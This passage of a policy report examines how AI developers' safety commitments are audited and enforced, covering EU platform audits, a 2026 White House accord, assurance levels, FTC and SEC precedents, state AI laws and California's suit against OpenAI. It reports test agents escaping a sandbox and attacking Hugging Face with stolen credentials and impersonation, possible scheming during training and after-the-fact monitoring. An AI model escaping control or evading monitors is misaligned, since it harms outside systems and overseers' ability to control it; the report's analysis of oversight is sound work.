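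All eight platforms passed. Seven had a tool for labelling posts, while X expected its users to type a hashtag such as #ad. FTI accepted the hashtags as compliant but recommended a proper tag. X refused, citing in part FTI's positive conclusion. YouTube passed even though its mobile app did not let people declare paid content in ordinary videos. None of the auditors had set a threshold, so a reader can't tell what would count as failing.

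### Verdicts on systemic risk

The duties on systemic risk were harder to audit than the duty to label paid posts. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed the reports on all 19 companies in the first round and found that auditors mainly checked procedures, such as whether a platform had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a countermeasure. For example, a platform must do an extra assessment before launching a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on risk, and at least three auditors recommended a clearer internal policy on when to do this. These auditors would have needed their own view of what counts as critical to say that a platform should have assessed a particular feature.

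Auditors gave no conclusion on some obligations. EY skipped 14 provisions for Facebook, including the main ones on systemic risk, because the Commission was investigating Facebook and might have evidence that EY had not seen. An industry group whose members include EY, KPMG and Deloitte had recommended this approach. Meta (2024) then announced that over 90% of the audit's conclusions showed full compliance. That percentage is hard to interpret because EY reached no conclusion on the provisions that worried the regulator most.

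FTI ignored the industry group's advice and gave X the only negative conclusions on systemic risk in the first round. X limits the reach of borderline posts instead of removing them, and FTI faulted it for describing this policy only as a safeguard without considering that leaving the posts up might also be a risk. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk and hired another firm, BDO, for the second audit. BDO withheld its conclusions wherever the Commission was investigating. The act allows a platform to change auditors, and some EU audit rules require rotation, but X's choice shows how easily a company can avoid a second bad report.

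Albert found that of the 19 companies that had published two rounds of reports by late 2025, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) examines the 2025 reports on 21 platforms and two search engines, though KPMG is itself a DSA auditor. Comparing verdicts from one year to the next is risky because, without fixed benchmarks, a reader can't tell whether a better verdict means that the platform improved or that its auditor became more lenient.

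Bertuzzi (2024), in *Facebook, TikTok, YouTube were diligently audited under EU digital rulebook, official says*, reports that a Commission official considered the first round largely a success and pointed out that many companies were already correcting themselves. Researchers have been less impressed. Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, argues that the value of an audit depended on which firm did it and how that firm defined key terms. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined reports on 19 platforms and search engines and found serious difficulties in how auditors verified even the companies' transparency data. These views are compatible, because an audit can get a company to make a list or fix an app without establishing whether the company has done enough.

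### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord is two pages long and creates no legal requirements. It commits each company to four layers of controls and audits but sets no dates for them. The companies agreed dates with the government in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By then SpaceX, which owns xAI, had replaced xAI on the list of companies.

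| Layer | What the company must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and keep models from hacking | Publish a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the audit |
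| Independent board committee | Oversee the other three layers | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Under the Accord, the external auditor is to assess whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", as quoted in WebIndia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The company decides what is intended, so if it designs a filter to stop 80% of requests for help with a biological weapon, a filter that stops 82% is operating as intended. The Accord therefore provides for a review of compliance with rules that the companies have yet to write. An auditor could also ask whether 80% is enough, but would have to find the criterion elsewhere.

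The clause on hacking is more useful because it describes an outcome rather than a procedure. Companies must ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Mascellino connects the clause with incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that summer. An auditor could ask each company for every such incident since 29 September and treat each one as a failure, however well the company's monitoring had followed the plan.

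The government had another possible source of criteria, a voluntary framework for evaluating AI models that it reviewed with companies in August. Fortune (2026) reported that the government did not publish the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called that decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules". Auditors may eventually see the framework, but outsiders can't check a company against it.

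### Hiring the auditor first

Under the December timetable, each company will have chosen its auditor up to a month before it needs any standards. A new auditor could use this short gap to learn how the company's systems work, but the two sides would normally have to fix the audit's scope, access and price in the contract without knowing what the auditor has to check. An accountant bound by ISAE 3000 would first need to establish that suitable criteria exist.

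The auditor may also help write the standards, as accountants did with COSO's framework, and would then have to judge its own advice. A company could also talk to several audit firms in December and choose the one that seemed least demanding about what the standards should contain.

A two-stage contract would avoid most of these problems. In December the company could hire a firm for the limited task of finding out what records and tests exist. Once the company had adopted its standards, the firm would assess whether they were suitable criteria, and either side could withdraw before the audit began. The word "internal" in the deadline suggests that each company will write its own standards, so auditors at different companies could be measuring quite different things. But the companies have also agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, so common criteria may follow.

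Illinois has allowed more time, almost 18 months, to work out how to do the audits. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

### What the critics ask for

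In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) complains that the Accord calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to make them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai asks for defined criteria, minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, review of the auditors' work and a statement in each report of what the auditor left out. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN also wants rules for auditors, partly so that careless firms can't undercut careful ones.

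Both critics work for firms that sell audits. Desai runs Schellman, which provides the kind of AI assurance the article recommends, and A-LIGN sells audits of technology companies. Rules that favoured accredited firms would bring both firms business and might exclude research organisations that understand the models better. Desai acknowledges, however, that such audits need technical evaluators as well as assurance professionals.

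The European experience supports their request for defined criteria more than their request for professional qualifications, because EY, KPMG and Deloitte were well qualified and still produced reports that readers could hardly compare. Public guidelines would help more than qualifications. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, had already recommended that federal agencies help create guidelines on what an AI audit covers and how auditors should conduct it.

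Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, doubts that voluntary measures can reduce the risks. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes him as arguing that the risks can be reduced only through legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. Better audit criteria would not answer his objection, because a company can read an excellent audit report and carry on as before, as X did.

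### Assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), published eight months before the Accord, sets out a much more detailed plan. It proposes that independent auditors with secure access to confidential information check developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their practices against predefined criteria. The criteria would come from law, technical standards, good industry practice and the company's own policies. This combines a compliance review with parts of an adequacy review, so a company with weak policies could still fail against the law or industry practice.

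The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to define their own measures instead of "simply validating companies' preselected approaches". Holznagel found EY doing something close to such validation at Facebook.

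To show how much confidence an audit deserves, they define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | How the auditors work | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | They rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system | The best of current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | They see more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
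| AAL-3 | They take still less for granted and examine the full range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | They can also rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels describe the strength of an audit's evidence, not the strictness of its criteria. An AAL-4 audit could establish almost beyond doubt that a company follows a bad policy. An AAL-1 audit against a demanding standard might be more useful to the public, despite its weaker evidence. Readers therefore need to know both the level and the criteria, and a company that advertises only the level warrants caution.

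Brundage and colleagues also want to protect audit criteria from gaming, which seems to conflict with the accountants' rule that readers must be able to see the criteria. An auditor can do both by publishing the criteria and keeping the test questions secret. In August 2026 Brundage's nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), reported a trial of this kind on Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. As MINT Research describes it, the test ran on secure hardware that hid AVERI's questions from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. AVERI agreed to proceed even though nobody could inspect all of the code, so the protection was incomplete. AVERI gave its results to Google in confidence, and the public learned how the test worked but not how the model performed.

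### What access to internal documents changes

If auditors had full access to a developer, reconstructed norms might seem unnecessary. An auditor with access to OpenAI's files, for example, could find out which rule, if any, GPT-6.1 Astra had broken, and nobody would need to guess at the internal standard.

An auditor who can see a developer's confidential standard would still need its public commitments to judge that standard. Suppose a developer has promised to release only models with "minimal" deception, and its confidential limit is deception in 5% of tests. A new model deceives in 4%, so it passes. But the developer had earlier withdrawn another model and told the public that a rate of 3% on the same tests was unacceptable. An outsider could reconstruct from this record a norm that 3% is not minimal. By that norm, the 5% limit is too high to keep the promise, and an auditor who looked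 only at the confidential limit would miss this.

The DSA audits are the best available evidence on this point because access was not the main problem. The law required platforms to give auditors all relevant data, and EY reported that Facebook had cooperated fully. EY also inspected the code of YouTube's recommendation system and confirmed that its main parameters matched YouTube's public description. But it gave no opinion on the design of the algorithms because it had not decided what a good recommendation system would have to do.

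Sometimes a company has no internal standard. Facebook had defined "without undue delay" as 72 hours for one obligation but had not defined the same phrase in another. AI developers that rely on an overall judgement by senior staff may have similar gaps. An auditor can usefully report such a gap, but then has to get the criterion from law, expert advice or the company's public statements.

Access helps most when criteria are already precise but outsiders can't test them. For instance, an auditor with access records could check Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new model for research. MINT Research reports that the safety organisation Apollo Research wants assessors to examine training runs as well as finished models, because signs of scheming may appear during training and disappear before release. Assessors could then check a developer's claim that no intermediate version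 had pursued a hidden goal, which outsiders would currently have to take on trust.

The company may still limit what the auditor can look into. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three independent investigators spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. But the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour had arisen during training, so they could not investigate its likely cause.

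A company's internal auditors should have fewer such limits, since they are meant to have unrestricted access to internal information, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025). They are the least likely to need a reconstructed norm to learn the company's rules. But their reports normally go to managers and the board, so customers and the public still depend on what the company chooses to publish.

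External auditors could reduce that dependence by publishing three things for each commitment: the public wording, the internal rule that staff apply, and their opinion on whether the rule is a fair reading of the wording. The DSA reports often contain the first two, which is how the public learned about Facebook's 72 hours and seven infringements. No AI developer has disclosed as much about the amount of deception it will accept. If an AI company won't let its auditor publish the internal rule, the auditor can still publish the opinion and explain which public statements it rests on.

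## How regulators and courts hold companies to their published statements

If a company misleads its customers, a regulator can take it to court, demand its internal documents and ask a judge to order changes to how it works. American regulators have enforced privacy and security promises this way since the late 1990s. Their cases suggest which sentences in a developer's safety framework a court might enforce and which it would dismiss as sales talk. California, New York and the EU have since written laws for the frameworks themselves.

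### What makes a statement deceptive

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency in the United States, enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Its 1983 policy statement on deception has three elements:

1. The company says, omits or does something that is likely to mislead.
2. It is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances, so a wild misreading doesn't count.
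3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do.

The FTC does not have to prove that a company intended to deceive anyone. It also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A developer that announces "our agents cannot leave the test environment" without having checked is therefore taking a risk, even if no agent has left.

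Suppose a developer advertises that outside experts test every model before release, then releases one that no outsider has tested. The claim was false, a reasonable customer would take "every" literally, and some customers would have bought from a competitor had they known. The FTC would not need to decide how much testing a model requires, because it could compare what the developer did with what it advertised.

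Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, promised in its privacy policy not to sell, rent or lend customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In 2003 it began renting out their names, addresses and phone numbers, along with the age ranges and sex of their children. About two months later it rewrote the policy to allow this, and applied the new text to people who had given their details under the old one. No general American privacy law stopped a company from renting out its customer list, but the FTC charged that breaking the original promise was deceptive and that applying the new policy retroactively was unfair. Gateway settled in 2004, giving up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals and agreeing not to share the older data without consent.

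The FTC held Gateway to the text in force when customers handed over their data, but the best rule for reviewing a safety framework is usually the text in force when the company acted. The difference makes sense because each of Gateway's customers gave up data on a known date in exchange for a known promise, while most people whom a dangerous model might harm have made no such exchange with its developer. The closest parallel to Gateway's customers is a customer who signed a long contract with a developer because of its framework.

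Deception law fits safety frameworks imperfectly for two other reasons. Few people choose a chatbot based on its developer's policy on biological weapons, so a regulator could struggle to show that a clause was material. Frameworks also mostly describe what a company will do, and a promise the company meant to keep but later broke is harder to call misleading than a false description of current practice. The FTC has nevertheless often treated broken privacy promises as deception.

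### How the FTC worked out "reasonable" security

If a company has promised nothing specific, the FTC can still argue that its conduct is unfair. The conduct must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefits to consumers or competition. Congress never spelled out what this meant for data security in general, so the FTC asked whether a company's security was "reasonable". It worked out what counted as reasonable from its own guidance, its earlier settlements and common industry practice, much as a reviewer reconstructs a norm from the public record.

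The hotel group Wyndham challenged this approach in court. In 2008 and 2009, hackers broke into its systems three times and stole the payment details of more than 619,000 customers. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had stored card numbers in readable text, used easily guessed passwords and failed to put firewalls in obvious places. Wyndham argued that it had never been told what counted as reasonable security.

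A federal appeals court ruled against Wyndham in 2015, holding that the company was entitled to fair notice that a court could find its conduct unfair, but not to detailed rules. The FTC had published a guide for businesses in 2007 that advised against many of the practices at issue, and had filed complaints against other companies with similar failings. The court added that Wyndham could hardly have been surprised by such a finding after hackers had broken in twice.

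By the same reasoning, an AI developer might have fair notice from published guidance and from past incidents, both its own and other developers'. The more often a failure has happened, the less detailed the guidance needs to be. But Wyndham's failings were basic, and a court might be less willing to find fair notice if the dispute were about which of two respectable methods a developer should have used to monitor agents.

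Settlements are also weaker evidence of a norm than they look. A company may settle because a trial would cost more than compliance, so even fifty settlements that require encryption show mainly what the FTC wants and what companies will accept. The privacy scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued in 2014 that the settlements still worked like case law, because lawyers studied them to advise clients. That makes them good evidence of what a careful company knew, but not of what a judge would have ordered.

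### The LabMD ruling

The case of LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory in Atlanta, showed the main weakness of a reasonableness standard. An employee had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file with the personal details of about 9,300 people to the software's other users. The FTC found LabMD's poor security unfair, and in 2016 it ordered the laboratory to set up a comprehensive security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

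In 2018 another federal appeals court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's carelessness had been unfair, but found that the order didn't tell the company to stop doing anything in particular. It required a complete overhaul of the company's data security, measured against "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness".

The court imagined the FTC later accusing LabMD of disobeying its order. The FTC's expert would testify that a reasonable programme includes a certain measure, which LabMD had not adopted. LabMD's expert would testify that a programme can be reasonable without it. Because the order doesn't mention the measure, a judge could not punish LabMD for leaving it out without adding a requirement to the order.

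After the LabMD ruling, the FTC began to write more specific orders, with requirements such as yearly staff training, access controls and encryption. Reviewers of voluntary commitments write specific indicators for a similar reason. "Test agents safely" is as hard to enforce as the LabMD order. If the indicator is instead "Do not run a hacking test unless a named employee is watching the network traffic", the developer knows what to do and a judge can check whether it did.

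However, a specific order can become outdated, and a company may then comply with it fully while ignoring a newer danger. The FTC's orders usually last twenty years, much longer than most rules about AI testing stay useful, so an order for an AI developer would need a procedure for revising it.

### What SolarWinds said about its security

SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. In December 2020 the public learned that hackers working for the Russian government had hidden malicious code in one of its products and used it to get into American government agencies and companies. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, accusing them of defrauding investors by overstating how secure the company was.

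SolarWinds had said in press releases, blog posts and podcasts that it took security very seriously. In a "Security Statement" on its website, written mainly for customers, the company also said that it enforced complex passwords and gave employees only the access they needed for their jobs. The SEC alleged that one password had been "solarwinds123" and that the company routinely gave employees administrator rights.

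In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds. He held that the press releases, blog posts and podcasts were puffery, too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. But he allowed the fraud claims over the Security Statement to proceed, because its sentences on access and passwords were specific enough to be false and the SEC had cited internal documents that contradicted them. SolarWinds had aimed the statement at customers, but investors could also read it.

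A judge at that stage assumes the alleged facts are true, so the ruling did not establish that SolarWinds had lied, and no court ever decided whether it had. In November 2025 the SEC permanently dropped the rest of the case, with no penalty for SolarWinds or Brown, and said its decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. The ruling is still useful as one judge's view of where puffery ends, but it doesn't bind other courts.

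By Engelmayer's reasoning, "safety is central to everything we do" is puffery, and "staff monitor every agent test around the clock" is a factual claim. "Robust monitoring" falls in between. A company can reduce its legal risk by replacing factual claims with puffery, but its customers and reviewers would then know less. Laws that require companies to publish a framework partly counter that incentive.

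### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. As Mondaq summarises the law, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any materially modified version, with a justification, within 30 days. It doesn't have to list each change, and changes to frameworks often go unannounced.

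SB 53 also bars misleading statements about compliance, according to Fortune (2026), which reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its model GPT-5.3-Codex. Penalties reach $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them.

SB 53's duty to comply covers cases that deception law misses. The attorney general doesn't have to show that a clause influenced any customer, or that the company never meant to keep it. It can be enough that the company didn't do something its framework said it would. But SB 53 makes only the company's written commitments binding, however weak they are.

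Legislators softened the bill before passing it. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, they exempted false statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. They also lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

That last change mattered in July 2026. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but only if someone dies or is injured or the harm is catastrophic. The law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI therefore had no duty under SB 53 to report that its agents had broken into another company. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that month that he still thought it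 was strong. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that by September he was calling the gap a mistake.

In August, OpenAI asked for a stricter California law that would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). The company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, and one industry executive suggested that costly new duties would also hold back its smaller competitors. Although a call for legislation isn't a promise, OpenAI would now have trouble arguing that it is unreasonable to expect developers to monitor their models this way.

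The law around SB 53 is still changing. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The state has also passed laws setting standards for independent audits of AI, which the governor's office calls the first in the nation (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). A comprehensive federal bill was still before Congress in mid-November.

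### The EU Code of Practice and New York's law

In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers them a way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. A company that signs the chapter on safety and security agrees to give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, several documents:

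- its full framework, within five business days of confirming it, and each later update on the same timetable, with a changelog that explains what changed and why;
- a report on each model, normally by the time it goes on the market, which explains why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable and what would change that judgement;
- reports on serious incidents, with first deadlines from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

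The code requires a company's framework to include its criteria for deciding that a risk is acceptable. Officials in Brussels may therefore already have the kind of rule that outsiders had to guess at when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The public may not see these criteria, because companies have to publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to deal with systemic risks. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts this with California, where developers publish their disclosures on their own websites.

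The code doesn't make a framework binding in quite the way SB 53 does. The Commission fines companies for breaking the AI Act, not for breaking the code or their own policies. A signatory that departs from its framework loses an easy way to show that it complies with the Act, but could still try to prove that it controlled the risk by other means.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and gives oversight to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

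| | California (SB 53) | EU (AI Act and code) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Who gets the framework | The public, with redactions | The AI Office in full, the public at most in summary | The public, with redactions |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours |
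| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine would be $300 million. California would have to prove 300 separate violations to reach the same sum. A large developer that considered only the financial cost of penalties would worry far more about the AI Office than about California, though a public lawsuit also does damage beyond the fine.

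### California's complaint against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over this and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two old and very general laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The public nuisance statute lets the state stop conduct that interferes with the health, comfort or property of a considerable number of people.

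Attorney General Bonta had signalled this use of the first law well in advance. He wrote in guidance, quoted in Orrick's *State Attorneys General on Applying Existing State Laws to AI* (2025), that the law covers "new, creative, and cutting-edge forms of unlawful, unfair, and misleading behavior".

*Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) lists the legal claims, and the complaint's introduction gives the story behind them. The main allegations draw on norms from different sources.

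| Where the norm comes from | What California alleges | How it supports the case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public assurances | OpenAI said it tested experimental models under strict control, constant oversight and robust monitoring, but for weeks it missed or ignored signs that agents had got out | As a fraudulent practice, meaning one likely to mislead the public |
| OpenAI's internal policies | OpenAI failed to comply with them | As evidence that the assurances were misleading |
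| Expert opinion and industry practice | OpenAI built highly capable models without safeguards that matched the risk, and left out protections that it puts on its released models | As an unfair practice |
| General law | OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials and impersonation, and interfered with other people's property | As fraud and as a public nuisance |

The allegations about public assurances most closely resemble those in SolarWinds. "Constant oversight" is a factual claim that records could contradict, for example by showing that nobody was on duty for a weekend. "Robust" monitoring and "secure" test environments are vaguer, and OpenAI could call them puffery. California would presumably reply that monitoring can't have been robust if OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

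The allegation about internal policies may be the most serious, but the introduction doesn't identify the policies. California also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state therefore probably doesn't yet know in much detail what OpenAI's internal rules say. If the case survives OpenAI's first attempts to have it dismissed, the state can demand those rules and question the staff who applied them. A judge could then compare the rules with OpenAI's public statements, which outside reviewers can't do.

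The introduction makes surprisingly little use of expert opinion and industry practice. It quotes current and former employees who see "a meaningful risk" of losing control of AI, but their statement addresses how bad the danger is and contains no rule for testing. OpenAI's treatment of its released models is a better benchmark. If the company thinks a model needs certain safeguards before customers can use it, California can ask why a more capable model needed fewer in the laboratory. OpenAI may answer that it removed the filters on purpose because it could not otherwise measure how well the models could hack. That would justify removing the filters, but it would also make a secure test environment more important.

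The nuisance claim doesn't depend on anything OpenAI promised. In 2017 a California appeals court held that lead paint manufacturers had created a public nuisance by promoting their paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. The manufacturers later settled for $305 million. Courts elsewhere have been less receptive. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court rejected a nuisance claim against an opioid manufacturer, partly because it thought nuisance law was poorly suited to regulating products. It may help California that its claim concerns OpenAI's own testing, not a product the company sold. OpenAI's public warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, also help show that it knew of the danger.

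### Why California didn't use SB 53

The complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, and Vinyas lists no claim under SB 53. SB 53's reporting duty excluded the incident, so it would not have helped the state. But the law's duty to follow a published framework applies whether or not anyone gets hurt. In principle, California could have looked for a clause in OpenAI's framework that the company had broken and used that breach as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

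There are plausible reasons not to enforce SB 53 against OpenAI. The law covers catastrophic risks, which Fortune describes as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, and the attack on Hugging Face fell far short of that. OpenAI's frameworks also leave many decisions to the judgement of its leaders, so a breach would be hard to prove. OpenAI could defend a false statement under SB 53 by showing that it was reasonable and made in good faith. Under the Unfair Competition Law, by contrast, the state needs to show only that the public was likely to be misled.

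The older law's penalties are much smaller, at most $2,500 per violation for each defendant. OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two OpenAI entities would owe at most $400,000 between them, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But a court could instead count each person who saw a misleading statement. If a million people saw it, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for each entity. The penalty may therefore depend more on the claims about OpenAI's statements than on the number of incidents.

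### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to target OpenAI alone for a problem that all the major AI labs have found (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). He also said that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. California says OpenAI has not engaged constructively, and the subpoenas and OpenAI's replies should show who is right.

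A company cannot defend itself against a charge of deception by showing that other developers have the same problem. If OpenAI said that it monitored its tests constantly and didn't, the statement was misleading whatever its competitors did. Evidence that other developers have the same problem is more relevant to a charge of unfairness, because it suggests that the whole industry was working to the same standard.

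American courts have long been wary of the argument, in negligence cases, that a company acted reasonably because it followed common practice. In 1928 two tugboats lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off the Atlantic coast. Neither tug had a working radio, so their captains missed storm warnings that would have led them to take shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but an appeals court held the owners responsible anyway. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Common practice among AI developers is likewise evidence of what is reasonable, but a court can decide that all of them should have done better, particularly if the missing precaution is cheap. OpenAI says its new safeguards have been expensive and have delayed research, which gives it a better argument than the tug owners had.

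### Suits over safety claims and warnings

Eight other states sued OpenAI on 14 October, mainly for making unfounded claims that its products were safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the statements at issue, some of which bind the company much more firmly than others. The claim that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable" is close to the puffery in SolarWinds. OpenAI's age ratings for its app, 12+ and 13+, are more specific, and parents use them to make decisions. The states also cite an unfulfilled pledge to devote more of the company's computing power to safety research. A court could check that pledge against the company's records if it included a figure and a date.

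Vinyas points out that most of those suits treat ChatGPT's users as the people OpenAI deceived, but California also treats the owners of the attacked systems as victims. Hugging Face's harm didn't come from believing a statement about test environments, which is probably why California needed the nuisance claim as well.

Four days before California sued, a group of nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' warnings rather than relying mainly on their assurances. For example, Amodei has put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

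A company's warning about a danger can show that the company knew about it, which matters for claims of unfairness and nuisance. But a warning isn't a commitment, so plaintiffs still need a norm from another source to show what the company should have done. If warnings become the main evidence against companies, their lawyers will advise them to say less about risk. SB 53 limits how far companies can follow that advice, because it requires them to publish assessments of catastrophic risk.

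Since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice, though California's supreme court has accepted that an organisation may qualify if it diverted staff time to fight the practice. The attorney general doesn't have to meet this requirement.

### What a court could order

California wants an injunction against the unfair practices and an order to "abate" the nuisance, which Vinyas calls somewhat underspecified. Other states have asked for more definite remedies, such as disclosing incidents or halting development of new models until third parties have verified the safeguards.

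An order to test models "with adequate safeguards" would be too vague, like the one in LabMD. That ruling doesn't bind California courts, but they also expect an injunction to specify what the defendant must do. The state could ask experts to write the details, and OpenAI would hire its own experts to dispute them. Starting with OpenAI's own assurances might be easier. A judge could order the company to have someone on duty during every test of an agent that can hack, and to report to the state within a day if an agent escapes. OpenAI would find it awkward to call constant oversight impractical after telling the public it was already doing it.

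## Disputes over whether frontier developers followed their own frameworks

No court has ruled on whether an AI developer broke its own safety framework. People have instead used system cards, press statements and blog posts to argue about compliance. The two sides often agree on most of what the company did but disagree about what its promise meant, or about a capability that only the company could measure.

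### GPT-5.3-Codex and three disputed words

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having High capability in cybersecurity, which means that it removes the bottlenecks that limit large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company wasn't certain the model could do this but couldn't rule it out, because the model had passed the thresholds on all three sets of hacking tests.

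A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists risks beside the safeguards they require. For High cybersecurity, these include "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". Such safeguards protect against the model itself, which might sabotage research or copy itself to an outside computer, rather than against a criminal customer. In the risk column, OpenAI warns that a model able to get past sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's control of all other risks "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a series of actions long enough for a cyberattack without human direction.

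OpenAI's staff were already using GPT-5.3-Codex. Zvi Mowshowitz's *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* quotes the company's announcement that early versions had helped debug the model's own training. OpenAI had monitored internally deployed models for five months, but the system reviewed a model's actions only after it had taken them. The company conceded in the system card that such monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

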